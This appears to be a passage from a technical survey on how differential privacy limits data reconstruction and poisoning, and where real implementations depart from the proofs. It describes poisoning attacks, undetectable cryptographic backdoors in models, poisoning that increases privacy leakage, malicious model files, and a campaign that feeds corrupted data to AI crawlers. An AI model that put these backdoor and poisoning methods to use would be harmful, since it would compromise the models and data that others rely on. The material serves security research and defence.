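A poisoning certificate is a guaranteed limit on how far planted records can change a model's answers. Differential privacy limits the effect of any one record, whoever wrote it, so the same privacy parameter ε limits both reconstruction and poisoning. The limit on poisoning is usually much weaker, because a poisoner typically plants more than one record.

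### From ε to a limit on reconstruction

In the reconstruction game, the adversary is missing one training record, z, and κ is the success probability of the best guess at z made without the model. Balle and colleagues proved that if training is ε-differentially private with δ = 0, no attack can succeed with probability above

e^ε · κ

The reason is a comparison between two training runs.

1. Train with an unrelated record in place of z. The model then contains no information about z, so any attack on it is a guess and succeeds with probability at most κ.
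2. Put z back. Only one record has changed, so the probability of any outcome rises by at most a factor of e^ε. One such outcome is that the attack's answer lands close to z.

For a random four-digit PIN, κ is 1 in 10,000. The table compares the limit for the PIN with the limit for an adversary who has already narrowed the record down to two equally likely candidates.

| ε | Picking the right one of two candidates | Finding the PIN |
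|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 0.03% |
| 3 | 95% | 0.2% |
| 8 | 99.97% | 30% |
| 10 | 99.995% | no limit |

At ε = 3, the guarantee is weak against membership inference but strong against someone trying to reconstruct the PIN. Developers who need to prevent only reconstruction can therefore use a larger ε, which requires less noise.

The formula is slightly loose, since it can exceed 1. For exact recovery of one of m equally likely records, an older result that Balle and colleagues cite gives the bound e^ε/(m − 1 + e^ε). That bound is 23 per cent for the PIN at ε = 8, and setting m = 2 gives the middle column of the table.

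For a whole image, κ can be extremely small. If the adversary knows only that a CIFAR-10 image, written as 3,072 numbers, lies somewhere in a ball of radius 1, and a guess within 0.5 of the image counts as a success, then κ is 0.5³⁰⁷² and the limit is negligible even at ε = 2,000. But real photographs fill only a tiny part of that ball, and an adversary may want only one detail. Hayes and colleagues give the example of a four-digit licence plate on a car, for which κ is 1 in 10,000. Their gradient attack, when it had no list of candidates, began to work well only at an ε between 100 and 1,000 on handwritten digits and between 1,000 and 10,000 on CIFAR-10.

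Balle and colleagues also proved a partial converse. Suppose an adversary must guess which of two records was used in training, and one is e^ε times as likely as the other. If, for any such pair, seeing the model never helps the adversary do better than always guessing the likelier record, then training is ε-differentially private. Protection against reconstruction by every adversary, including very well-informed ones, therefore amounts to differential privacy.

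### Tighter limits for DP-SGD

The number ε is a summary, and a calculation that uses the actual noise can give a much better limit. *Setting ε is not the Issue in Differential Privacy* (2025) explains the guarantee as a restriction on statistical tests: any test of whether a record was in the data must have either many false alarms or many misses. Let f(α) be the lowest possible rate of misses for a test with a false-alarm rate of α. Kaissis, Hayes and colleagues (2023), in *Bounding data reconstruction attacks with the hypothesis testing interpretation of differential privacy*, proved that reconstruction succeeds with probability at most

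1 − f(κ)

The two training runs above show why. A success in the run without z is a false alarm, which happens at a rate of at most κ. A success in the run with z is a correct detection, and no test with that false-alarm rate can detect z in more than 1 − f(κ) of cases. If we know only one pair (ε, δ) for the training, the limit becomes e^ε·κ + δ.

For DP-SGD with every record in every batch, T steps and noise of standard deviation σC, the limit has a closed form:

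Φ(Φ⁻¹(κ) + √T/σ)

Here Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. With 100 steps and σ = 5, the guarantee is ε ≈ 10 for δ = 0.00001. For the PIN, the formula e^ε·κ + δ gives a bound above 2, which is uninformative because a probability can't exceed 1. The direct formula gives 4.3 per cent.

The limit has no closed form when training uses smaller random batches. Hayes and colleagues estimate it by simulation, and Kaissis and colleagues use an approximation that takes about 1.5 seconds even for very long training runs. To test whether the limit is tight, Hayes and colleagues built an attack for an adversary with a list of candidate records. At each step, the adversary subtracts the known records' gradients from the noisy total and measures how well each candidate's clipped gradient aligns with the remainder. The adversary then picks the candidate with the highest score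 over all steps.

They ran this attack with ten candidates, so guessing would succeed 10 per cent of the time, and kept ε at 4. When each batch contained about 1 per cent of the data, the limit was about 20 per cent and the attack succeeded about 15 per cent of the time. When each batch contained 99 per cent of the data, the limit was 35 per cent and the attack succeeded 32 per cent of the time. The attack is therefore close to the best possible. Two training runs with the same ε can also carry quite different risks. Kaissis and colleagues explain that the runs match at a single pair (ε, δ) but have different curves f.

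A tight limit is useful mainly because it allows less noise and therefore higher accuracy. Hayes and colleagues retrained the last layer of an image classifier on CIFAR-10 and got 62 per cent accuracy at ε = 1, 89 per cent at ε = 10 and 94 per cent without privacy. Kulynych, Gomez and colleagues (2025) proved in *Unifying Re-Identification, Attribute Inference, and Data Reconstruction Risks in Differential Privacy* that 1 − f(κ) also limits attribute inference and one form of re-identification. They then trained a text classifier so that no attack could gain more than 15 percentage points over guessing. Their calculation required less noise than an older method for the same promised protection, which raised accuracy from 52 to 70 per cent.

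They also recalculated the risk from the state-level part of the 2020 US Census release, which has ε = 10.6. The upper limit on an attack's gain over guessing is more than 99 percentage points with a standard conversion, 73 with an intermediate method, and 52 with their method.

These limits depend on choices outside the mathematics. Kulynych and colleagues warn that an organisation can make a release look safe by assuming an adversary who knows very little, which lowers κ. In federated learning, the limits also depend on who adds the noise. If clients add it before sending their gradients, the limits apply to the server, but if the server adds it afterwards, they apply only to people who see the result. The limits also require actual noise. Fernandez-de-Retana and colleagues found that DP-SGD greatly reduced gradient leakage with a moderate loss of accuracy, while a variant that used explicit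 regularisation instead kept its accuracy but failed to stop the reconstructions.

### The same limit applied to poison

Changing one record multiplies the probability of any outcome by at most e^ε, so changing k records multiplies it by at most e^(kε). This property is called group privacy.

Ma, Zhu and Hsu (2019), in *Data Poisoning against Differentially-Private Learners*, turned it into a limit on attacks. Let C(θ) be a cost that is never negative and that the attacker wants to make small, such as the distance between the trained model and a model the attacker would prefer. The learner is random, so the attacker can only aim at the expected cost J. An expected cost is the sum, over all thresholds a, of the probability that the cost exceeds a:

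J = ∫ Pr[C(θ) > a] da

Changing k records can shrink each of these probabilities by at most a factor of e^(−kε), so it can shrink the total by no more than that:

J(poisoned) ≥ e^(−kε) · J(clean)

The table gives the smallest share of the original cost that an attacker could possibly reach.

| ε | 1 record | 10 records | 100 records |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 0.1 | 90% | 37% | 0.005% |
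| 1 | 37% | 0.005% | practically 0 |
| 8 | 0.03% | practically 0 | practically 0 |

At ε = 0.1, an attacker with ten records can't reduce the cost by more than 63 per cent, which is a meaningful guarantee. At ε = 8, a single record could in principle reduce it by 99.97 per cent. Many developers would accept ε = 8 for protection against reconstruction, but it guarantees almost no protection against poisoning.

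A non-zero δ weakens the result further, because the term it adds also grows with k. With ε = 1 and δ = 0.00001, changing ten records raises that term to about 0.13. Ma and colleagues point out that no attacker can reduce a positive cost to zero under pure differential privacy, but that a finite number of records might be enough when δ is above zero.

Calculating directly from the actual noise gives a tighter bound here too. In DP-SGD with full batches, adding k records shifts each sum by up to k times as much as adding one, so √T/σ in the formula for reconstruction becomes k√T/σ. With 100 steps and σ = 100, ε is about 0.34. If a wrong answer has a probability of 1 per cent on clean data, the group privacy bound on that probability after adding ten records is about 30 per cent, while the bound from the direct calculation is 9 per cent.

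Neither calculation gives a useful guarantee against large amounts of poison. To limit the effect of the 250 documents in the language-model experiments to a factor of e, or about 2.7, a developer would need ε = 0.004. Tighter mathematics would not remove this weakness entirely. Suppose someone publishes the average of 10,000 numbers between 0 and 1, and makes it private at ε = 1 by adding noise, typically about 0.0001. An attacker who controls 1,000 of the numbers can move the average by up to 0.1, which is a thousand times the typical noise.

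Ma and colleagues attacked private learners. On 317 artificial records at ε = 0.1, an attacker seeking a high loss could bring it to 0.60 by altering 10 records and to 1.79 by altering all of them. On a dataset of 1,598 wines at ε = 1, altering 100 records substantially raised the predicted quality of a bad wine. The attacks still did less damage than the theoretical limit allows. Either they were too weak, or the limit is too pessimistic because it ignores how the learner works.

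### Converting between private and robust estimators

Statisticians have long studied robust estimators, which give nearly the same answer when someone corrupts part of the data. Cynthia Dwork and Jing Lei pointed out the similarity between robustness and differential privacy in 2009, and theorems now convert each property into the other.

Robustness follows directly from privacy through group privacy. Suppose an ε-differentially private estimator misses the truth by more than α with probability at most β on clean data. After k changes to the data, that probability is at most e^(kε)·β. With ε = 0.5, ten changes and β = 1 in a million, the bound is about 0.015 per cent. But with β = 1 per cent, the bound is greater than 1 and guarantees nothing. The estimator therefore has to be extremely reliable on clean data for its privacy to make it usefully robust.

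The opposite conversion starts with an estimator that has m possible answers and whose answer moves by at most α when anyone changes up to k records. For each possible answer t, let c(t) be the smallest number of records that someone would have to change to make the estimator return t. The private version picks t at random with probability proportional to

exp(−ε·c(t)/2)

Changing one record changes every c(t) by at most 1, which makes the choice ε-differentially private. The original answer has c(t) = 0, and any answer more than α away from it has c(t) above k. The private version therefore picks an answer that far away with probability below m·e^(−εk/2). With m = 1,000 possible answers, ε = 1 and an estimator that withstands k = 28 changes, the private version's answer is more than α from the original less than 0.1 per cent of the time.

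In 2023 Hilal Asi, Jonathan Ullman and Lydia Zakynthinou proved that, for estimates of a few numbers, converting a robust estimator into a private one loses almost no accuracy. The lowest error an ε-private estimator can achieve is essentially the lowest error possible for an estimator that withstands about 1/ε corrupted records.

The condition on the number of possible answers is hard to meet for neural networks. If each of ResNet-18's 11 million parameters could take 1,000 values, the original training method would have to withstand about 150 million changed records at ε = 1. Finding c(t) may also be computationally infeasible. The conversion is much more practical for a single prediction, where m is only the number of classes.

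### Robust models that leak

A robust method still needs added randomness to be private. For example, the median of 1,001 salaries resists poisoning well because changing a few salaries moves it only to a nearby value, but publishing it reveals one employee's exact salary.

Partition and vote has the same problem. Its training is deterministic so that the certificates hold, and Balle and colleagues note that deterministic training can't be private in any useful sense. If two candidates for the missing record lead to different models, an informed adversary can train with each and check which result matches the released model. An ensemble can therefore be certified against hundreds of planted records and still reveal for certain who was in its training data.

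Keeping the models secret and randomising the answers fixes this. One added record changes at most one vote, so the operator can pick each class with probability proportional to exp(ε·votes/2). With 620 votes for "cat", 300 for "dog" and ε = 0.1, "dog" is about nine million times less likely than "cat". The wide margin that protects the answer from poisoning also keeps it accurate under privacy noise. But each answer adds to the privacy loss, and simply adding the losses from a hundred answers gives ε = 10.

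Sosnin and colleagues make similar use of the bounds from Abstract Gradient Training. Methods that add noise to predictions usually add enough for the worst possible dataset. If a certificate shows that one record can barely affect a prediction on the actual dataset, less noise may be enough. The certificate depends on private data, so Sosnin and colleagues use a smoothed measure of stability, which changes only gradually from one dataset to the next.

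### When data can imitate a malicious gradient

A data poisoner can influence training only through the records it supplies, but a hostile client in federated learning can send any update it likes. Computer scientists call such a client Byzantine, and some researchers have argued that the threat is unrealistic when trusted organisations own the machines. Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues (2022) proved in *An Equivalence Between Data Poisoning and Byzantine Gradient Attacks* that in some systems, well-chosen data can do the same harm as arbitrary updates.

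Their theorem concerns personalised federated learning, in which each user n keeps a local model θₙ and a penalty pulls all the local models towards a shared model ρ. Suppose each model is a single number and the penalty is ½(ρ − θₙ)². The shared model then settles at the average of the local ones. Nine honest users have so much data that their models stay at 1, and a tenth user wants the shared model to be 0.

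- **With gradients:** at ρ = 0, each honest user sends 0 − 1 = −1, for a total of −9. The attacker sends +9, and the shared model stays at 0.
- **With a false model:** a local model of −9 produces the same gradient, since 0 − (−9) = 9.
- **With data:** the attacker collects ordinary inputs x, labels each one −9x, and trains honestly. With enough records, the local model comes out very close to −9.

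The last step requires that a user with enough data always recovers the model that generated the data. Farhadkhani and colleagues proved this for linear and logistic regression. The theorem also requires convex losses, a constant learning rate and a gradient attack that converges.

For linear regression with this squared penalty, the attacker needs only one record, but its features must grow in proportion to the number of users, N, and its label in proportion to N². A simple outlier check could catch such a record. The attacker can instead use about N² records of ordinary size.

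In a test on MNIST, ten honest users held 6,000 images each, and an attacker tried to make the model label every digit as the next one up. The attacker worked out the honest users' combined gradient from the last change in the shared model, then sent a gradient that would cancel it and move the model towards the target. The attack succeeded, as did a version that used 2,000 poisoned records against the 60,000 honest ones. The gradient attack failed when the penalty was the distance between models instead of the squared distance, because this limits each user's influence on the shared model to a fixed maximum.

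Because of the equivalence, impossibility results for gradient attacks also apply to data poisoning. If F of N users are hostile, no algorithm can guarantee that the distance between the shared model and the honest average is less than F/(N − F) times the largest disagreement between honest users. With 10 hostile users and 100 honest ones, this limit is a tenth of that disagreement. Hostile users can pass for honest people with unusual preferences, so an algorithm that ignored them would also have to ignore real minorities.

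The theorem does not cover deep networks. Swapping two neurons changes the parameters but not the function, so more than one set of parameters could have generated the data. The theorem can still cover a last layer trained on top of a fixed network, if the attacker can produce inputs with any required features.

Bouaziz and El-Mhamdi (2024) experimented on deep networks in *Inverting Gradient Attacks Makes Powerful Data Poisoning*. They took a malicious gradient and used gradient inversion to search for records that would produce it. With as little as 1 per cent poisoned data, they reduced neural networks to the accuracy of random guessing. Gradient cancelling, by comparison, lowered ResNet-18's accuracy by about 14 percentage points with 3 per cent poisoned data.

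When two records have the same gradient, inversion is easier for a poisoner than for a spy, because the spy has to work out which record the client holds and the poisoner can use either. However, the record a poisoner needs may not exist. In the one-parameter model with θ = 1 and y fixed at 6, the gradient 2x(x − 6) never falls below −18, so no record produces a malicious gradient of −20.

Bouaziz and El-Mhamdi describe their setting as a worst-case scenario. A record that produces a malicious gradient at one set of parameters may produce a different one a few training steps later. Someone who plants data once, before training, therefore faces a harder problem than an attacker who can respond to the model as it changes.

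### Poison that makes a model reveal more

An adversary can also use poisoning to learn about other people's data. *Truth Serum* (Tramèr, Shokri and colleagues, 2022) adds one step to the usual privacy game by letting the adversary contribute some records of its own before training. After training, the adversary can only query the model.

A nearest-neighbour classifier, which labels an input by majority vote of the k closest training records, shows how this works. Let k = 3, and suppose the adversary wants to know whether a record (x, y) is in the data. The adversary plants two copies of x, one with the right label and one with a wrong label, and a third record very close to x with the same wrong label. A single query on x then reveals whether the real record is present. If it is, the three closest records are the copies of x, and the right label wins 2 to 1. If it is absent, the third planted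 record takes its place among the closest three, and the wrong label wins 2 to 1.

The planted records turn the private record into a tie-breaker. Planting many correct copies of it would not work, because the model would then memorise x whether or not the real record was in the training data. The result is less clean for neural networks, but the same idea works well on them.

| Attack | Poison | Without poison | With poison |
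|---|---|---|---|
| Membership, CIFAR-10 (members found at a 0.1% false-alarm rate) | 8 images | 7% | 59% |
| Finding a six-digit secret in a language model's training text (median guesses) | 64 sentences | 9,018 | 230 |

Poisoning increased the risk most for records that had been the safest. It is normally hard to tell whether an ordinary photograph was in the training data, because the model would classify it correctly either way, but poisoning makes it as exposed as an outlier. Measurements on clean data can therefore badly understate the risk to typical people. Tramèr and colleagues also question the value of cryptographic protocols that let several parties train a model without sharing their data. A party can follow such a protocol and still choose its own data so that the trained model reveals more about the others' data.

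Differential privacy limits this attack because its guarantee holds for every dataset, including a poisoned one. At a false-alarm rate of 0.1 per cent and with negligible δ, an adversary can find at most e^ε × 0.1 per cent of members, or 0.27 per cent at ε = 1. Finding 59 per cent is possible only if ε is at least 6.4. The attack without poison was consistent with an ε of about 4.2, so a developer who estimated ε from that attack alone would have underestimated it.

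Later work makes large values of ε harder to defend. In 2024 Shanglun Feng and Florian Tramèr tampered with the weights of pretrained models so that anyone who fine-tuned them would expose individual training records. Their attacks came close to the theoretical limit when the fine-tuning used differential privacy. Developers usually justify a large ε by arguing that real attacks fall far short of that limit, but this argument fails if they can't trust the pretrained model.

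Planting more records weakens the guarantee against poisoning but not the guarantee for other people's data. If an adversary plants 250 documents in the training data of a model with ε = 1, the group privacy bound allows the probability of a harmful answer to rise by a factor of up to e²⁵⁰, which is too large to be a useful limit. The 0.27 per cent limit on finding someone else's record stays the same, even with a million planted documents.

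That guarantee weakens only when the secret itself appears in several records. Kulynych and colleagues note that for models trained on web text, the unit protected in practice is often a single document, but one person's details can appear in many. If a phone number is in ten documents, the factor for learning it is e^(10ε), the same as for ten poisoned records.

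## Where the models and real systems come apart

Every limit calculated from ε applies to the algorithm in the proof, which may differ from the program that runs. The usual proof for DP-SGD relies on Poisson subsampling, in which each record enters each batch independently with a fixed probability. Most software instead shuffles the data and cuts it into equal batches, because fetching random records from a large dataset is slow and fixed-size batches suit the hardware. Many developers have shuffled their data but reported the ε for Poisson subsampling.

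### Shuffled batches

Chua, Ghazi and colleagues (2024), in *How Private are DP-SGD Implementations?*, compared Poisson subsampling with shuffling for one pass through the data in 10,000 steps, with δ at one in a million. At a noise level of σ = 0.5, Poisson subsampling gives an ε below 1.96, while shuffling gives an ε above 10.99. With shuffling, one record can therefore change the probability of an outcome by a factor of nearly 60,000, compared with about 7 for Poisson subsampling. Taking the records in a fixed order gives an ε of 10.997, so shuffling adds almost no protection at this noise level.

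The leak comes from the equal batch sizes. Suppose each batch holds 100 records and every record except one has a clipped gradient of −1. The remaining record has a gradient of +1 if it is present and 0 if it is blanked out. Every batch sums to −100 except the one with that record, which sums to −98 or −99. The adversary can use the other records to identify that batch, and then only has to tell −98 from −99 through the noise. Under Poisson subsampling, the adversary can't infer where this record is from the positions of the others.

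That calculation assumes that the adversary sees every noisy gradient and that the data are the worst possible. *To Shuffle or not to Shuffle* (Annamalai, Balle and colleagues, 2024) measured the leakage from real training runs by playing the distinguishing game many times. If an attack has a false-alarm rate α and a miss rate β, ε must be at least ln((1 − α − δ)/β).

| Case | ε under Poisson subsampling | ε is at least |
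|---|---|---|
| Calculated, σ = 0.5 | 1.96 | 10.99 |
| Calculated, σ = 1.3 | 0.031 | 0.26 |
| Measured, clothing images, batches of 100 | 1.0 | 3.46 |
| Measured, clothing images, batches of 1,000 | 1.0 | 0.96 |
| Measured, batches formed first and then shuffled | 0.1 | 1.00 |

The attack found no violation with batches of 1,000, although a stronger attack might. The gaps appeared mainly with small batches and with adversaries who could insert their own gradients. Chua and colleagues proved that shuffling has the smaller δ when ε is large enough, so shuffling is not always worse.

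The best reply to this objection is a sampler that is practical to both run and analyse. In *Balls-and-Bins Sampling for DP-SGD* (2024), Chua, Ghazi and colleagues assign each record independently to a random batch. Each record still appears once per pass, as with shuffling, but the batch sizes vary and the positions of the other records no longer reveal its own. At the same noise level, models were about as accurate as with shuffling, and in the settings tested the privacy guarantee was similar to or better than that of Poisson subsampling. *Trade-off Functions for DP-SGD with Subsampling based on Random Allocation* (2026) gives explicit formulas for this kind of sampler.

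### Arithmetic that rounds

Privacy proofs also assume exact real-number arithmetic, but computers round. Suppose a calculator keeps four significant digits. If the true answer is 0, adding noise can give 0.01234. If the true answer is 1, getting 0.01234 would require noise of −0.98766, which the calculator can't produce because it has five digits. Anyone who sees 0.01234 therefore knows that the true answer was 0, not 1. This breaks ε-differential privacy for every finite ε.

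Ilya Mironov found this flaw in the standard way of programming Laplace noise. Susag and Hsu (2026), in *Verifying ε-Differential Privacy Bit by Bit*, confirmed it by computing the exact probability of outputs in 16-bit arithmetic. In a program designed for ε = 1, some outputs were possible for only one of the two true answers compared, 0 and 1. They also checked Mironov's repair, which rounds the noisy answer to a coarse grid that doesn't depend on the data. For the same two inputs and a nominal ε of 1, the repaired program satisfied ε = 1.06.

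DP-SGD has a similar weakness, although it uses Gaussian noise, which computers generate differently. Jin, McMurtry and colleagues (2021), in *Are We There Yet?*, attacked Opacus, a widely used library for private training. Their adversary saw the noisy gradient of one batch of 64 handwritten digits and had to decide which of two candidate batches had produced it. The model had 26,010 parameters, each of which gave the adversary a noisy number to test for impossible values. The adversary was right up to 92.56 per cent of the time. That accuracy would require an ε of at least 2.5, but the claimed values ran from 0.1 to 0.68. The attack did better with more noise, because computers round large numbers more coarsely. It worked when one batch contained a digit unlike all the others, but did no better than guessing when the batches were similar.

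The maintainers of Opacus proposed a fix after Jin and colleagues reported the flaw. A more thorough remedy is to draw the noise from a discrete distribution, which avoids rounding. But Jin and colleagues found that two programs for doing this took longer to draw larger noise, so an observer who timed the program could estimate the noise and subtract it. Discrete noise also needs its own proof, because many analyses of DP-SGD rely on exactly Gaussian noise and don't automatically carry over (*Dithered Gaussian Mechanism for Randomness-Efficient Differential Privacy*, 2026).

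### Files that run code

Most of the games treat a trained model as θ, a list of numbers, but a downloaded model is a file, and some file formats can run code when loaded. Pickle, a common Python format, allows this by design, and its documentation warns against opening untrusted files. A malicious file can take over the computer before the model produces any output. A certificate that no set of 100 planted records could change the model's outputs would still be true, but it would not protect against this attack.

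A model file can be dangerous to load even if it doesn't use Pickle. *Lifecycle-Aware Dynamic Analysis for Secure ML Model Execution* (Digregorio, Di Gennaro et al., 2026) describes CVE-2025-1550, a flaw in the supposedly safe file format of the Keras machine-learning framework. An attacker could exploit how Keras rebuilds a model's components to run any code when the model was loaded, even with safe mode on. Hugging Face, the largest site for sharing models, added detection rules for this flaw, but other scanners on the site still missed it weeks later.

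Digregorio and colleagues therefore watch what a model does to the computer instead of searching the file for known tricks. Loading a model, running it and training it each require only a narrow set of actions, such as reading certain files, and their tool flags anything else. It made no observed errors on 77,974 models from Hugging Face and 31 demonstration attacks. The researchers already had those attacks, so the result is weaker evidence about attacks nobody has yet devised.

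Manadhata and Wing's definition does cover this case, because the loading function is a direct entry point and the file is an untrusted data item. Their metric, however, leaves out the attacker's skill and resources. The games omit the danger because they begin after the file is open. A developer can try to make the games' premise true by accepting only files of weights. This reduces the risk, but someone still has to supply the code that defines the network, and the user has to trust that code too.

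### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

Suppose a bank pays a company to train a model that approves or rejects loans. The company delivers the model and keeps a secret key. Anyone with the key can alter a rejected application very slightly and get it approved. Testing the model on ordinary applications won't reveal this, because the altered ones are extremely rare.

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, proved that more careful testing can fail as well. They call a backdoor undetectable if no algorithm that runs in polynomial time can distinguish the backdoored classifier from an honestly trained one with more than negligible advantage. They have two main constructions:

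- **For a tester who can only submit inputs.** A trainer can put a backdoor into any model using digital signatures, the method that proves who wrote an electronic message. The backdoored model changes its answer only when the input hides a valid signature. Finding even one input on which it differs from the original would mean forging a signature. Someone who has seen altered inputs still can't make new ones.
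- **For a tester who can see everything.** For a method called random Fourier features, the trainer runs the prescribed algorithm on the bank's own data and tampers only with the random numbers. No efficient test can find the backdoor, even with the weights, the training data and the random numbers, provided that a problem from lattice cryptography is hard. A similar result covers ReLU networks with one hidden layer, under a different hardness assumption.

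Both constructions require the attacker to train the model, or at least control the finished network or the random numbers. A later construction, in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2026), is undetectable even to testers with unlimited computing power, and *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) applies the idea to modern networks.

The threat doesn't extend to every attacker who poisons training data. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) considers an attacker whose secret rule affects training only through the labels of the poisoned records. If the model can learn the rule from those records, a defender with as many labelled examples as the attacker used can recover it by running the same training. If the rule is too hard to learn, the model can't learn it either, and the backdoor fails. In experiments on four language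 models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, either the attacker and the defender both succeeded or both failed. The defender needs representative examples of triggers, which may be hard to get. The proof also excludes attackers who optimise the poisoned inputs themselves.

When the trainer is the attacker, it may be possible to remove a backdoor without finding it. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, start from an old method for correcting unreliable programs. Suppose a program P adds and subtracts whole numbers modulo n but gives wrong answers on a random 15 per cent of inputs. To compute x + y, draw a random number u and use P to calculate

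(x + u) + (y − u)

This takes three calls to P, and all three are correct about 61 per cent of the time. Repeating the calculation with new values of u and taking the most common answer therefore almost always gives the right sum. The method works even if P is always wrong on x + y, because it never calls P on that input.

For a model that predicts a number, the user can replace a suspicious input with a set of random-looking ones and combine the answers. A backdoor that affects only rare inputs will hardly ever affect these answers. Adding a little noise to the input is less reliable, because an attacker can corrupt the model's answers for all inputs near the chosen one.

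The method doesn't require trusting the model, but the correct answers must follow a simple pattern. The proofs cover answers close to a linear function, a polynomial or certain yes-or-no rules such as shallow decision trees. Goldwasser and colleagues show that some assumption about the data is unavoidable, and they present the work as preliminary evidence that the approach could help real models.

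The bank could also supply the random numbers and demand a proof that the company used them correctly. This addresses the second construction, which relies on tampered randomness. But producing the proof takes considerably more work than the training, and the bank must already know which algorithm it wants.

### Attackers who don't compute gradients

Attackers choose the easiest method that works, but formal models usually don't account for effort. In 2022 Giovanni Apruzzese and colleagues summed up the objection as "real attackers don't compute gradients". *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023) reports that Apruzzese and colleagues could not identify anyone who had computed gradients to craft a real-world attack. Their argument mainly concerns inputs designed to fool a trained model. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based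 Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) adds that outsiders attacking network intrusion detection systems have no access to the gradients and that simple blind changes are more practical.

Published lists of real attacks can also exaggerate the danger. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) reviewed supposedly real cases and found that academics had carried out some of them without malice, where it was unclear who would want to attack. Realistic tests of gradient inversion suggest that the danger of leakage may be exaggerated too.

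However, a proof that covers every attack within a budget also covers the low-effort ones. Gradients often only speed up a search that an attacker could carry out by trial and error. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) notes that an adversary could try random changes and keep the best instead of using its gradient-based attack. The objection is stronger against defences that take a lot of resources and stop only gradient-based attacks.

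Poison Fountain is an attack that takes very little effort and requires no gradients or knowledge of the models from its participants. Landymore (2026) reported on the campaign in *Engineers Deploy “Poison Fountain” That Scrambles Brains of AI Systems* in January, a week after its launch. It asks website owners to hide links in their pages that lead AI companies' crawlers to an almost endless supply of corrupted data, mostly computer code containing bugs. The organisers say they want to damage machine intelligence because they consider it a threat to humanity. A source told *The Register* that members work for major US AI companies.

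Little is known about its effect. At launch, it was unclear how many sites would join or whether AI companies could easily filter out the data. In August 2026, TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* described a growing movement, but growing support does not show that any model has been damaged.

The theory suggests that the organisers have chosen a difficult goal, because general damage, unlike a simple backdoor, depends on what fraction of the data is poisoned. Their material would also have to survive filtering. But the formal models can't predict how many people will volunteer, and that number may matter more here than any of the formal results.

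### Finding a wrong assumption

Defenders of formal models reply that writing an assumption down lets other people discover that it is wrong and correct it. The history of shuffling supports them. Abadi and colleagues stated in 2016 that they assumed independent sampling "for ease of analysis", although in practice the data were shuffled. In March 2024 Chua and colleagues calculated how much the difference mattered, and by December they had a replacement for shuffling. *Scalable DP-SGD* (Chua, Kumar and colleagues, 2024) also showed how to run Poisson subsampling on large datasets. Google then used a version of this method to train the language model in *VaultGemma* (2025), with ε at most 2 for each sequence of 1,024 tokens.

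Written claims also let testers check whether software behaves as declared. In *Privacy in Theory, Bugs in Practice*, Cebere, Erb and colleagues (2026) ran privacy software on two datasets that differed in one record, using the same random numbers both times. They then checked whether the internal values differed between runs by more than the software's declared maximum. They found 13 violations in 12 libraries. Ordinary testing can easily miss such bugs because a model with broken privacy protection often trains more smoothly and becomes more accurate, as McKenna, Andrew and colleagues (2026) explain in *JAX-Privacy*.

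Finding an error doesn't guarantee that developers will fix it. *Revisiting the Provable-Auditable Privacy Gap of DP-SGD* (2026) reports that many large implementations still use shuffling because it is more efficient. The reply also works only for stated assumptions. The games that give an adversary or a user the parameters θ don't include a premise that the model file is safe to open, so checking their premises would not have exposed the flaw in Keras.
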